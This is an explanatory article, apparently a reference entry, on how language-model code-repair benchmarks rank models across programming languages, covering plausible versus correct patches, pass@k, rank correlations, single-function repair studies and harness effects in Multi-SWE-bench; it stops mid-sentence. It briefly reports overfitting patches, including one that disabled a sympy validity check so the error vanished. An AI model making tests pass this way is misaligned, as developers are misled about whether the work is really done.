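# Code repair by language models across programming languages: why the ranking of models changes

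## How code repair is tested and how models are ranked

Automated program repair fixes faulty code without a human writing the change, which is called a patch. Older repair tools mutated the code until its tests passed, or filled in templates of common fixes. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models, which learn from vast collections of text and code. There are dozens of these models, and they are usually compared by how many bugs they repair in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of known bugs. Benchmarks in different programming languages do not always rank the models in the same order. A model may rank first in Java but lower in Python, and judging whether that reflects skill or an accident of testing requires knowing how the scores are produced.

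### One bug, its failing test and a patch

The function below should list the prime numbers up to a given maximum. It comes from *QuixBugs*, a set of 40 short programs that Lin, Koppel and colleagues published in 2017. Each program comes in matching Python and Java versions and has a bug on a single line.

```python
def sieve(max):
    primes = []
    for n in range(2, max + 1):
        if any(n % p > 0 for p in primes):
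            primes.append(n)
    return primes
```

The fourth line should admit a number only if dividing it by every prime found so far leaves a remainder. The word `any` demands just one such prime, and while the list is still empty there is none, so no number ever gets in. A test is a call with a known right answer. Here `sieve(2)` should return `[2]`, and the function returns an empty list, so the test fails. The patch changes one word:

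```diff
-        if any(n % p > 0 for p in primes):
+        if all(n % p > 0 for p in primes):
```

*Conversational Automated Program Repair* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) shows a language model repairing this bug. The model's first attempt kept `any` and reversed the condition. This made `sieve(2)` return `[2]`, so the failing test passed, but `sieve(4)` now returned `[2, 4]` instead of `[2, 3]`. After being shown that result, the model switched to `all` in its second attempt but wrongly ended the loop one number early. Its third attempt passed every test.

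If `sieve(2)` had been the only test, the first attempt would have counted as a success. Researchers therefore call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, and *correct* only if it also does what the developer intended in every other case. *ComPass* (2026) calls a plausible but incorrect patch an *overfitting patch*, the common term, because it fits the tests and little more.

### Repairing a function and resolving an issue

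*On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) divides repair into fault localisation (finding the faulty code), generating candidate patches, and validating them against the tests. The two main test formats differ mostly in how much of the localisation the model has to do.

In single-function repair, the tester gives the model the faulty function. The simplest prompt in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) contains the function, a statement that it has a bug and a request for a fixed version. Richer prompts add the failing test and its error message, or a comment just above the faulty lines. The tester then runs the project's tests on each answer.

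Models repair far more bugs when they are told which function to fix. Campos and colleagues measured this effect on 100 bugs from Defects4J, a long-standing Java test set, by replacing the known location with the output of an automated tool. The tool ranks functions by how likely they are to contain the bug, based on which code the passing and failing tests execute. Its top three functions included the right one for only 28 of the 100 bugs. The models' first-try success rates, which were all below 20% with the known location, fell by 8 to 16 percentage points.

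Issue resolution is repair at the scale of a repository, which holds all of a project's code. The model gets the repository and a written problem report, called an issue, and must produce a patch that passes hidden tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with tasks from Python projects. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the developer's fix changes about 33 of those lines. The model has to find them without a failing test to guide it. Some issues ask for a new feature, so the task is somewhat broader than fixing bugs.

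The hidden tests come from the change with which the project's developers originally settled the issue. Jimenez and colleagues ran them before and after that change and kept two groups:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the developer's fix and pass after it. They check whether the reported problem is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They check whether a new patch has broken something that used to work.

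In the prime-number example, `sieve(2)` is a fail-to-pass test. A call to `sieve(1)`, which should return an empty list and already does, is a pass-to-pass test. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The resolved rate is the share of tasks that a model resolves, but it doesn't show which ones. In one early setting, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91, yet Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did. When two models resolve such different tasks, a different selection of tasks could change their ranking.

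A codebase of this size does not fit into one prompt, so the model works through a harness, or scaffold, which is software that lets it read files, run commands and submit a patch. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) distinguishes pipelines, in which human designers fix the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses each action based on the results of the last one. A resolved rate therefore measures the model and harness together. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened, in the harness SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands.

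Each repair benchmark covered one language until 2017, when Lin and colleagues built the first parallel set, with the same programs in more than one language. Issue-resolution benchmarks later expanded too, from the Python projects in SWE-bench to sets such as SWE-bench Multilingual, for which Yang and colleagues gathered 300 tasks in nine other languages.

### How far a passing patch can be trusted

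Overfitting was common among the older repair tools. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) ran five of them on the 40 Java programs in QuixBugs and obtained 64 plausible patches, of which 33 were overfitting (*A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*).

Language models tested on real repositories do better, but the problem persists. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined plausible patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. They then generated extra tests and found that 29.6% of the plausible patches behaved differently from the developer's fix. A difference is not necessarily an error, but on close inspection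 a little over a quarter of these patches were certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that the reported resolved rates were about six percentage points too high.

One of their cases resembles the first attempt at the prime-number function. In a certain mode, the mathematics library sympy gave an error when creating a point with ordinary coordinates, because a check wrongly identified them as imaginary. The generated patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the error but also allowed coordinates that really were imaginary.

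Human reviewers are harder to satisfy than tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by models released up to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches did not work, and others worked but were badly written.

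Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct patches, and others had tests too thin to catch incomplete ones.

Errors of this kind matter less for a ranking than for an absolute score if they affect all models equally, but they may not. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in its sample, which a ranking by tests alone would miss. Differences between languages could also distort rankings. If the Go projects in a benchmark had less thorough tests than the Python projects, a model that writes careless patches would look better in Go than it should. However, these studies produce too many patches to inspect by hand. Campos and colleagues generated about 195,000 and settled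 for plausibility, citing earlier work in which it correlated strongly with correctness. Nearly all rankings in this field are based on plausible patches.

### Counting successes with pass@k

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, so a single attempt per bug is a noisy measurement. The standard remedy is to generate several patches and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated patches passes the tests, averaged over bugs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual way to estimate it. For each bug, generate n patches and count the number c that pass. Then

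pass@k = average over bugs of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k patches, picked at random from the n, all come from the n−c failures. One minus that is the chance of at least one success.

Suppose a model generates 15 patches for a bug, and 3 of them are plausible. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 12/15 = 0.20. For k = 5, there are 792 ways to choose five patches from the 12 failures and 3,003 ways to choose five from all 15, so the formula gives 1 − 792/3,003, or about 0.74. Using the first-try rate of 0.20 to compute 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67 instead. This calculation in effect allows the same patch to be chosen more than once, and its answer is too low on average.

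The choice of k can change the order of models even within one language. Suppose one model produces 3 plausible patches out of 15 for every bug, while another always repairs three bugs in ten and never repairs the rest. The second model scores higher at k = 1 (0.30 to 0.20) but lower at k = 5 (0.30 to 0.74). Reversals in real results are milder. On 60 Go tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), GLM-4.7 leads Opus 4.5 at k = 1 (17.2% to 15.0%) but trails it at k = 3 (23.3% to 25.0%). The 95% confidence intervals at k = 1 are more than 15 percentage points wide, so neither order is reliable.

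A very large k also narrows the differences between models' scores. In *How Small is Enough?*, Kusama, Shu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 patches per bug on the 40 Python programs and counted a bug as fixed if any patch passed. Phi-3, a model small enough for a laptop, fixed 38 and the much larger Codex fixed 39, so the test could barely separate them. Issue-resolution results usually come from one attempt per task, which makes the resolved rate a pass@1 score. A comparison between languages has to use the same k throughout, or it will mix up the effect of the language with the effect of extra attempts.

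### Level differences, rank flips and transfer

People who ask whether a model's repair skill "generalises" to another language may be asking about level differences, rank flips or transfer. A level difference occurs when all models score lower in one language than in another but keep the same order. A rank flip occurs when model A beats model B in one language and loses to it in another. Transfer is improvement in one language caused by training, examples or experience in another.

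The invented scores below, in per cent, show the difference between changes in score level and changes in which model ranks higher. They include one set of Python results and three possible sets of Go results for two models.

| | Python | Go, equal drop | Go, unequal drop | Go, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Model B | 50 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Average | 55 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
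| A's lead over B | 10 | 10 | 6 | −6 |

The average falls by 30 points in every version of Go. If both models drop by that amount, their order and the gap between them stay the same, and someone choosing between them would pick A for both languages. The models swap ranks only in the reversed column, where the average is no lower than in the others.

Measuring transfer between languages requires an experiment that gives a model extra material in one language, tests it in another, and compares it with the same model without the extra material. A table of rankings cannot show transfer, because training on Java might raise every model's Python score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

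Differences in score between languages are also hard to interpret when each language has its own benchmark. Lin and colleagues pointed out that such benchmarks contain different bugs, so a lower score in Go may only mean that the Go bugs are harder. Jiang and colleagues likewise advise against comparing absolute resolved rates between families of benchmarks, but consider the relative ranking of models useful as a reference. The ranking is safer because all the models face the same tasks within each language.

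A level difference becomes a rank flip through model-by-language interaction, the part of a score explained neither by the model's overall strength nor by the language's overall difficulty. The interaction equals the score minus the model's average and the language's average, plus the average of all the scores. With the equal drop, A's interaction in Python is 60 − 45 − 55 + 40 = 0. With the order reversed, A's average is 41, and its interaction is +4 in Python and −4 in Go. With the unequal drop, its interaction is +1 in Python and −1 in Go, which narrows A's lead but doesn't reverse it.

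Interaction is therefore necessary for a real rank flip, but it often occurs without one. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The two models' drops are equal in points but not in proportion, since A loses half its score and B loses three fifths. A reversed order stays reversed under any such change of scale, so flips are a more robust sign of interaction. However, noise in the measured scores can easily produce a flip by accident, because two closely matched models can swap places even when their underlying success rates show no interaction.

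With more than two models, a rank correlation summarises how far two orderings agree, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. Spearman's version, for m models without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank in one language and its rank in the other. If five models keep their places except that the top two swap, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A correlation that high is compatible with a different winner in each language. If instead the leader in one language comes last in the other and the remaining four each move up a place, the sum is 20 and ρ is 0, although those four have kept their order among themselves. Small fields make the measure jumpy: with three untied models it can take only the values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

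## Four languages, four different winners: a study of single-function repair

Campos and colleagues gave 13 language models faulty functions to repair in Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, and a different model came first in each language. Even within one language, the winner changed with the prompt.

### The models, the bugs and the prompts

Six of the models are closed: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and GPT-4o. The other seven are open-weight models, ranging from CodeGemma, with 7 billion parameters, to three models with 70 billion. All 13 date from early 2025 or before, and later generations have superseded them. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra hold the top four places on Vals AI's *ProgramBench leaderboard*. The study is therefore still useful for understanding how the ranking changes between languages,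 but no longer for choosing a model.

The bugs come from four existing collections, one per language. For the first experiment, the team kept only the bugs that they could reproduce and that the developers had fixed by changing one continuous block of lines (a hunk).

| Language | Bug set | Published | Bugs in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Defects4J | 2014 | 264 |
| JavaScript | BugsJS | 2021 | 72 |
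| PHP | BugsPHP | 2024 | 129 |
| Python | BugsInPy | 2020 | 82 |

Each of these sets has its own projects and bugs, so they are not parallel. They also differ in age, and the older ones have had longer to leak into training data.

Each model produced 15 patches per bug, in three runs of five. The prompt contained no worked examples, and the model could not revise a patch that failed. In the first experiment, the prompt contained only the faulty function and a general instruction to repair it. Campos and colleagues left out the failing test to imitate cases where a developer has none. Without a symptom to work from, a model has to identify something that looks wrong in the code or reproduce the project's real code from memory.

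The paper appeared in June 2025, and a later revision changed some scores. The tables below use scores from the first version, and figures from the revision are labeled in the text.

### The winner in each language

The seven models that did best in Java had the following pass@1 scores, in per cent. The last two rows give the range of scores for the other six models.

| | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python |
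|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | **22.69** | 11.55 | 13.60 | 7.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.53 | 12.11 | 17.44 | 8.92 |
| o3-mini | 20.14 | 9.20 | 12.63 | 10.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.83 | 11.39 | 14.39 | **12.81** |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.74 | **14.48** | 13.44 | 7.28 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 17.57 | 11.67 | **18.43** | 6.56 |
| GPT-4o | 16.40 | 10.29 | 14.55 | 4.82 |
| Best of the other six | 15.30 | 8.89 | 10.89 | 5.44 |
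| Weakest of the other six | 1.39 | 4.86 | 2.41 | 1.13 |

The revision puts Gemini 2.0 Flash at 12.51% in Python and doesn't change any of the four winners. The same four also win at pass@5, but by quite different margins. In PHP the distilled R1's lead grows from 1 point to 6.5, while in JavaScript Haiku leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.14 points.

Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest average over the four languages, 14.75%, but comes second in Java, JavaScript and PHP and third in Python. Someone who picked a model by its average would therefore have got a good all-rounder, but not the best model for any of the four languages.

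The winners' leads are small. In Java, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 2.2 points ahead of the runner-up, which is equivalent to repairing fewer than six more of the 264 bugs. In each of the other three languages, the lead is equivalent to fewer than two bugs. The revised paper compares models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two models' results on each bug, ranks the differences by size, and compares the sums of the ranks favoring each model. The result is significant if an imbalance that large would rarely arise by chance. Because the test compares results bug by bug, it can detect a small but consistent advantage that the averages would hide. But a lead equivalent to one or two bugs is weak evidence of a consistent advantage, and the sampling error of a single score on 72 to 264 bugs is larger than any of the four leads.

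Some pairs of models change order between languages, with swings much larger than the gaps between winner and runner-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats the distilled R1 by 5.1 points in Java and loses to it by 4.8 in PHP. Haiku trails o3-mini by 2.4 points in Java and leads it by 5.3 in JavaScript. Any real model-by-language interaction in these data is more likely to be found in pairs like these than in the differences between the top two models.

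DeepSeek made the distilled R1 by training a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The distilled model is therefore closely related to the plain Llama 3.3 70B, which Campos and colleagues also tested. It scores 2.3 points higher than the plain model in Java, 2.8 in JavaScript and 1.1 in Python. In PHP it scores 9.2 points higher, almost exactly double the plain model's score. Better reasoning in general would not obviously favour PHP so heavily. The gap could come from the extra training, from how the two models format PHP, or from chance in a set of 129 bugs, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

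### How far the four orders agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the ranking of models is between two languages. We calculated the values below ourselves from the pass@1 scores for the function-only prompt in both versions of the paper.

| Java compared with | All 13, first version | All 13, revised | Top seven, first version | Top seven, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
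| JavaScript | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| PHP | 0.79 | 0.79 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Agreement between the rankings is high across all 13 models, but weak or absent among the seven that are strongest in Java. Listed in their Java order, these seven rank 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 3 in PHP, which gives a Spearman's ρ of −0.32. Of their 21 pairs, 13 swap places between Java and PHP.

The division between stronger and weaker models hardly changes across languages. The same seven models fill the first seven places in Java, JavaScript and PHP. In Python, the one exception is that GPT-4o drops just behind Llama 3.3. The same four models come last in every language: the two CodeLlama models, DeepSeek Coder and CodeGemma. Java scores range from 1.39% to 22.69% across all models but only from 16.40% to 22.69% among the top seven, so a difference of a few points could reorder the top seven but would not move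 a weak model into that group.

With only seven models, chance often produces correlations as strong as −0.32, so this value does not show that the PHP order reverses the Java order. ρ has to reach about 0.79 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. The safer reading is that the Java order among strong models was no guide to their PHP order. These correlations are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. The paper's revision changed the scores modestly, and the correlation between Java and Python among the top seven fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

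A second study from the same month also suggests that models far apart in performance keep their order across languages. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) covers Java, C/C++ and Python, with six bug sets and more than 600,000 patches. CodeLlama, which Meta tuned for code, consistently beat the larger general-purpose LLaMA across several of the sets. Campos and colleagues found the opposite order in all four languages for the versions they tested, with Llama 3.3 ahead of both CodeLlama models. Which family does better seems to depend more on the versions and the set-up than on the language.

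In the tests by Campos and colleagues, the CodeLlama model with 13 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter version in all four languages. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, larger models tended to repair more bugs, but smaller ones produced some correct patches that the larger ones missed. Campos and colleagues likewise found bugs that only one of their models could fix, so pooling patches from two models raised success rates.

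### Indentation and the Python result

Five of the top seven models did worst in Python. The other two, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did slightly worse in JavaScript than in Python. The poor Python results surprised Campos and colleagues, who looked through the patches and traced most of the problem to indentation.

Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to show which lines belong together. Java, JavaScript and PHP use braces, and the spacing is there for human readers. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a method in a bank-account class refuses withdrawals that would empty the account exactly, because it uses `>=` where it should use `>`. A model finds the fault and corrects the comparison, but it spaces the body as if the function stood alone, outside any class:

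```python
class Account:
    def withdraw(self, amount):
    if amount > self.balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    self.balance -= amount
```

The repair is correct, but the line after `def` isn't indented further than `def` itself, as Python requires. Python rejects the file before running any of it, so every test that needs the file fails, including those that passed before the patch. In Java, the same mistake would make the method harder to read, but it would still work.

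Most of the models often made indentation errors. The Gemini models made far fewer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did especially well. It also came first in Python, though it was fourth in Java and PHP and fifth in JavaScript. It may well have won in Python because more of its patches ran.

Its lead would then be a matter of output format, which is easy to fix outside the model. Wen et al. (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, looked for errors in generated code that a program could correct without understanding the task. They found missing imports, surplus code after the function, and inconsistent indentation. All three are predictable, confined to a small part of the code, and easy to fix, and their tool handles indentation in its first step. Campos and colleagues recommend adding a formatting step when using these models to repair Python.

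An example, again with invented numbers, shows why such a step could change the ranking. In 100 answers, model A produces 12 plausible patches and breaks the indentation 10 times, while model B produces 8 plausible patches and breaks the indentation 50 times. Among the patches that can run, A succeeds in 12 of 90, or 13%, and B in 8 of 50, or 16%. B may therefore be better at repairing code, despite making more indentation errors. But dividing by the share of patches that run isn't a reliable correction, since a model may make more indentation errors in long functions, where it would have failed anyway.

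Format cannot be the whole explanation, though. o3-mini lacked the Gemini models' tidy indentation but still came second in Python, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro in third. A formatter also cannot fix every patch. It can shift a whole function four spaces to the right, but if a `return` statement is at the wrong depth, it cannot determine whether the statement belongs inside the loop or after it, because the spacing there is part of the program's logic.

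Of the four first places, Gemini 2.0 Flash's in Python has the most mundane explanation, which is proper indentation. That helps a developer who pastes answers straight into a file. But the result is poor evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash understands Python bugs better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet does, because nobody has rescored the two models' patches after running them through a formatter.

### What the failing test changes

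For the remaining experiments, the team tested six of the more promising models on a sample of 100 bugs per language, now including bugs whose fix changes several separate blocks of a function. They reran the function-only prompt and compared it with one that also gave the names and code of the failing tests and their error messages. The table shows pass@1 in per cent for the three languages that use braces.

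| | Java, function only | Java, with test | JavaScript, function only | JavaScript, with test | PHP, function only | PHP, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 15.10 | **48.50** | 6.32 | **51.99** | 13.33 | **45.04** |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.02 | 45.18 | 8.19 | 43.93 | 14.08 | 39.06 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 17.16 | 35.56 | **12.86** | 36.67 | 17.50 | 38.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.27 | 34.16 | 9.82 | 28.06 | 17.87 | 27.96 |
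| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **19.44** | 33.03 | 8.66 | 26.53 | **21.11** | 31.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 10.11 | 12.31 | 8.05 | 23.93 | 12.78 | 28.24 |
| Average | 15.2 | 34.8 | 9.0 | 35.2 | 16.1 | 35.2 |

When the prompt includes the failing test, the four languages have two different winners at pass@1 instead of four. In three of them the leader is o3-mini, which rises from last of the six models to first in JavaScript. In Python, the distilled R1 leads with 40.07% to o3-mini's 35.69% in the revised figures.

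The rest of the ranking also becomes more consistent across languages when the models are given the test. For these six models, the rank correlation between Java and JavaScript rises from 0.26 with the function alone to 1 with the test, meaning all six rank in the same order in both languages. Between Java and PHP, it rises from 0.60 to 0.83. These correlations are again this reference's calculations from the first version of the paper. It is harder to tell how Python compares, because the revision lowered the distilled R1's score with the test from 53.19% to 40.07%.

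The differences in average score between the three languages also disappear when the models see the test. The six models averaged 9% in JavaScript and about 16% in PHP when they saw only the function, and about 35% in all three languages when they also saw the test. This suggests that the faults in the JavaScript code were harder to identify from the code alone, but not harder to repair.

Part of the new agreement has a purely statistical cause. Java scores ranged from 10% to 19% with the bare prompt and from 12% to 49% with the test, and the same amount of noise reorders models less when their scores are further apart. But the wider spread doesn't explain why the extra information helped some models more than others. In Java, o3-mini gained 33 points and Qwen 2.5 Coder gained 2. The leaders with the test, o3-mini and the distilled R1, are both reasoning models, which work through a problem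 at length before they answer. They may have benefited from having an error message to work backwards from, though this is a guess. Their advantage was not overwhelming, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in Java, JavaScript and PHP.

The comparison is also flawed because the two prompts differ in wording as well as information. Campos and colleagues took the function-only prompt from one earlier study and the prompt with the test from another, *RepairBench*. The difference in wording matters most for Python, where a different template could easily change how a model lays out its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 8% to 29% in Python, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from knowing the error and how much from better indentation.

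o3-mini's lead is not equally firm for every sort of bug. Over all models and languages, the success rate with the test was 45% for bugs with a one-line fix, 34% for longer fixes in one block and 28% for fixes in several blocks. In JavaScript o3-mini led in each of these groups. In PHP it led clearly only on the one-line fixes, with 59%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a point ahead of it on the longer single blocks, and the distilled R1 drew level on fixes in several places. A PHP set with fewer one-line bugs might have had another winner.

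### What marking the faulty line changes

Campos and colleagues also tried telling the models where the fault was without telling them what had failed. They put the comment "TODO: Fix here:" directly above each faulty piece of code, a format they chose because it worked best in their preliminary trials. The comment marked where the faulty code began but not where it ended.

The hint's effect varied by language. In Java it raised the scores of all six models, from less than a point for Gemini 1.5 Pro to nearly nine points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In JavaScript it more than doubled the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini, but slightly lowered Qwen 2.5 Coder's. In Python the changes were small, and two models scored lower. In PHP the hint lowered the scores of four of the six models. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 21.11% to 14.36% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 17.87% to 13.75%, while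 the distilled R1's drop from 17.50% to 17.39% is too small to be meaningful.

It is unclear why telling a model where a PHP bug is should make the bug harder to fix. A comment may lead the model to change only the line beneath it when the right fix needs more, but that would apply in Java as well. With 100 bugs, some of the losses may be noise. Campos and colleagues conclude that researchers should test such hints in more than one language. This is sensible, because a team that tested the comment only in Java might have recommended it for other languages too.

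Setting the three prompts side by side, on the same 100 bugs per language, gives these leaders at pass@1:

| Prompt | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1, distilled | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Faulty line marked | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1, distilled | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Failing test added | o3-mini | o3-mini | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1, distilled |

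In Java, a different model wins in each of the three rows. The first row uses the same function-only prompt as the first experiment, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet won on the 264 bugs there, while Gemini 1.5 Pro leads by 0.4 points on the new selection of 100. (Haiku, the earlier winner in JavaScript, was not among the six models.) Changing the prompt or the bugs can therefore change the winner within one language, as changing the language did in the first experiment.

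The Java order changed again when the models had to rely on the automated localisation tool. The distilled R1 fell from third of the six to last, with 0.31%. In the first version of the paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro led with 8.25%. The revised version puts it at 3.33%, behind o3-mini at 3.64%, and at such low success rates a few patches decide which model comes first.

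## How the harness and the mix of tasks change the order

When models repaired single functions, changing the prompt or the selection of bugs was enough to change which model came first. Issue resolution adds a harness and replaces isolated functions with whole projects, of which a benchmark can include only a few per language. Either the harness or the choice of projects can reorder the models, even if no model is better at one language than another. The clearest case is a benchmark that ByteDance published in April 2025, with scores for every combination of nine models, three harnesses and eight languages.

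### Multi-SWE-bench and its winners

*Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,632 tasks from 39 projects in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The team built them much as SWE-bench's tasks were built, but ran each project's whole test suite instead of only the relevant tests. This process left 2,456 candidates. Sixty-eight annotators then checked whether each issue was clear and its tests adequate, which eliminated about a third. For Python, the team used the 500 existing tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

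All three harnesses were built for Python, and the team adapted them to the other languages. MagentLess is a pipeline that always locates the fault before writing the patch. MSWE-agent and MopenHands are agents adapted from SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table shows the best model in each language and its resolved rate in per cent.

| | Tasks | MagentLess | MSWE-agent | MopenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
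| Python | 500 | o1, 48.20 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45.80 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 52.20 |
| Java | 128 | DeepSeek-R1, 22.66 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23.44 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21.88 |
| TypeScript | 224 | DeepSeek-V3, 6.70 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.16 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.61 |
| JavaScript | 356 | o1, 5.06 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.78 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.06 |
| Go | 428 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.84 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.48 |
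| Rust | 239 | o3-mini, 7.95 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, 6.69 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15.90 |
| C | 128 | o3-mini, 3.91 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.59 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.59 |
| C++ | 129 | GPT-4o, 6.98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.63 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14.73 |

These scores are out of date. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of 642 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks are different, but nobody would now expect a leading model to fail nine out of ten Go issues. The old scores are still useful because they separate the effect of the harness from that of the language, which few later studies do.

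In each of the two agent columns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads or ties for the lead in seven of eight languages, which suggests that models do not specialise by language. The MagentLess column alone would suggest that they do, since six different models lead across the eight languages.

The MagentLess winners also have small leads, of nine tasks for o1 in Python and one or two tasks in other languages. Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's leads are just as small (two tasks in Java and in JavaScript under MSWE-agent), but in Python it resolves 85 more tasks than the runner-up under MSWE-agent and 66 more under MopenHands.

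### One language, three orders

Python is the best language for isolating the effect of the harness, because it has the most tasks and the highest scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about the same on Python in all three harnesses (44.6%, 45.8% and 52.2%). But o1 drops from 48.2% under MagentLess to 28.8% under MSWE-agent and 16.0% under MopenHands, and falls from first place to seventh. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore ranks first on Python under MSWE-agent and MopenHands mostly because other models' scores fell.

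For someone using an agent, switching to the other agent would have changed the ranking of the nine models more than switching from Python to Java. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the models' published scores, is only 0.20 between the Python rankings under the two agents, MSWE-agent and MopenHands. Under each agent, the Python and Java rankings correlate at 0.85. The Python ranking under MagentLess correlates at 0.67 with the one under MSWE-agent and at 0.37 with the one under MopenHands, and the Python and Java rankings under MagentLess correlate at 0.41. In most of the other languages, the models resolved so few tasks that a correlation would mean little.

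A single pair of models shows how misleading a flip between languages can be when it comes from one harness. These are the resolved rates of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1:

| | Python, o3-mini | Python, DeepSeek-R1 | Java, o3-mini | Java, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagentLess | **46.40** | 42.20 | 5.47 | **22.66** |
| MSWE-agent | **28.60** | 2.00 | **16.41** | 9.38 |
| MopenHands | 20.40 | **26.00** | **10.16** | 8.59 |

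Under MagentLess, o3-mini does better than DeepSeek-R1 in Python, but DeepSeek-R1 does better in Java by a wide margin. Under MSWE-agent, o3-mini leads in both languages. Under MopenHands, DeepSeek-R1 leads in Python and o3-mini leads in Java, though by only two tasks. o3-mini's weaker Java result under MagentLess therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to repair Java.

On TypeScript, changing the harness reverses the order of two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolves 25 of the 224 tasks (11.16%) under MSWE-agent but only 5 (2.23%) under MopenHands, while its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, goes from 18 to 26. The other seven models all score below 1.5% under MopenHands, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception. MopenHands may have had trouble with TypeScript projects that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was able to work around, but Zan and colleagues do not give a cause.

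### Faults that depend on the language

Some of the harness problems were plain software faults that appeared only in certain languages. Zan and colleagues found and repaired several of them.

In C and C++, an agent that builds the project to test its fix leaves compiled files behind. These files ended up in the patch, and git then failed to apply it. The team configured git to ignore such files.

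The trouble in Go arose because MopenHands turned tabs into spaces when it displayed a patch. Go code is normally indented with tabs. A patch file includes a few unchanged lines around each change, and git applies the patch only if those lines match the project's code. With the tabs gone, the lines no longer matched, and git rejected repairs that may have been correct. The team avoided this by saving the patch to a file and reading it from there. The error came from MopenHands, unlike the Python indentation errors in single-function repair, which the model made itself.

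Other weaknesses remained in the published results:

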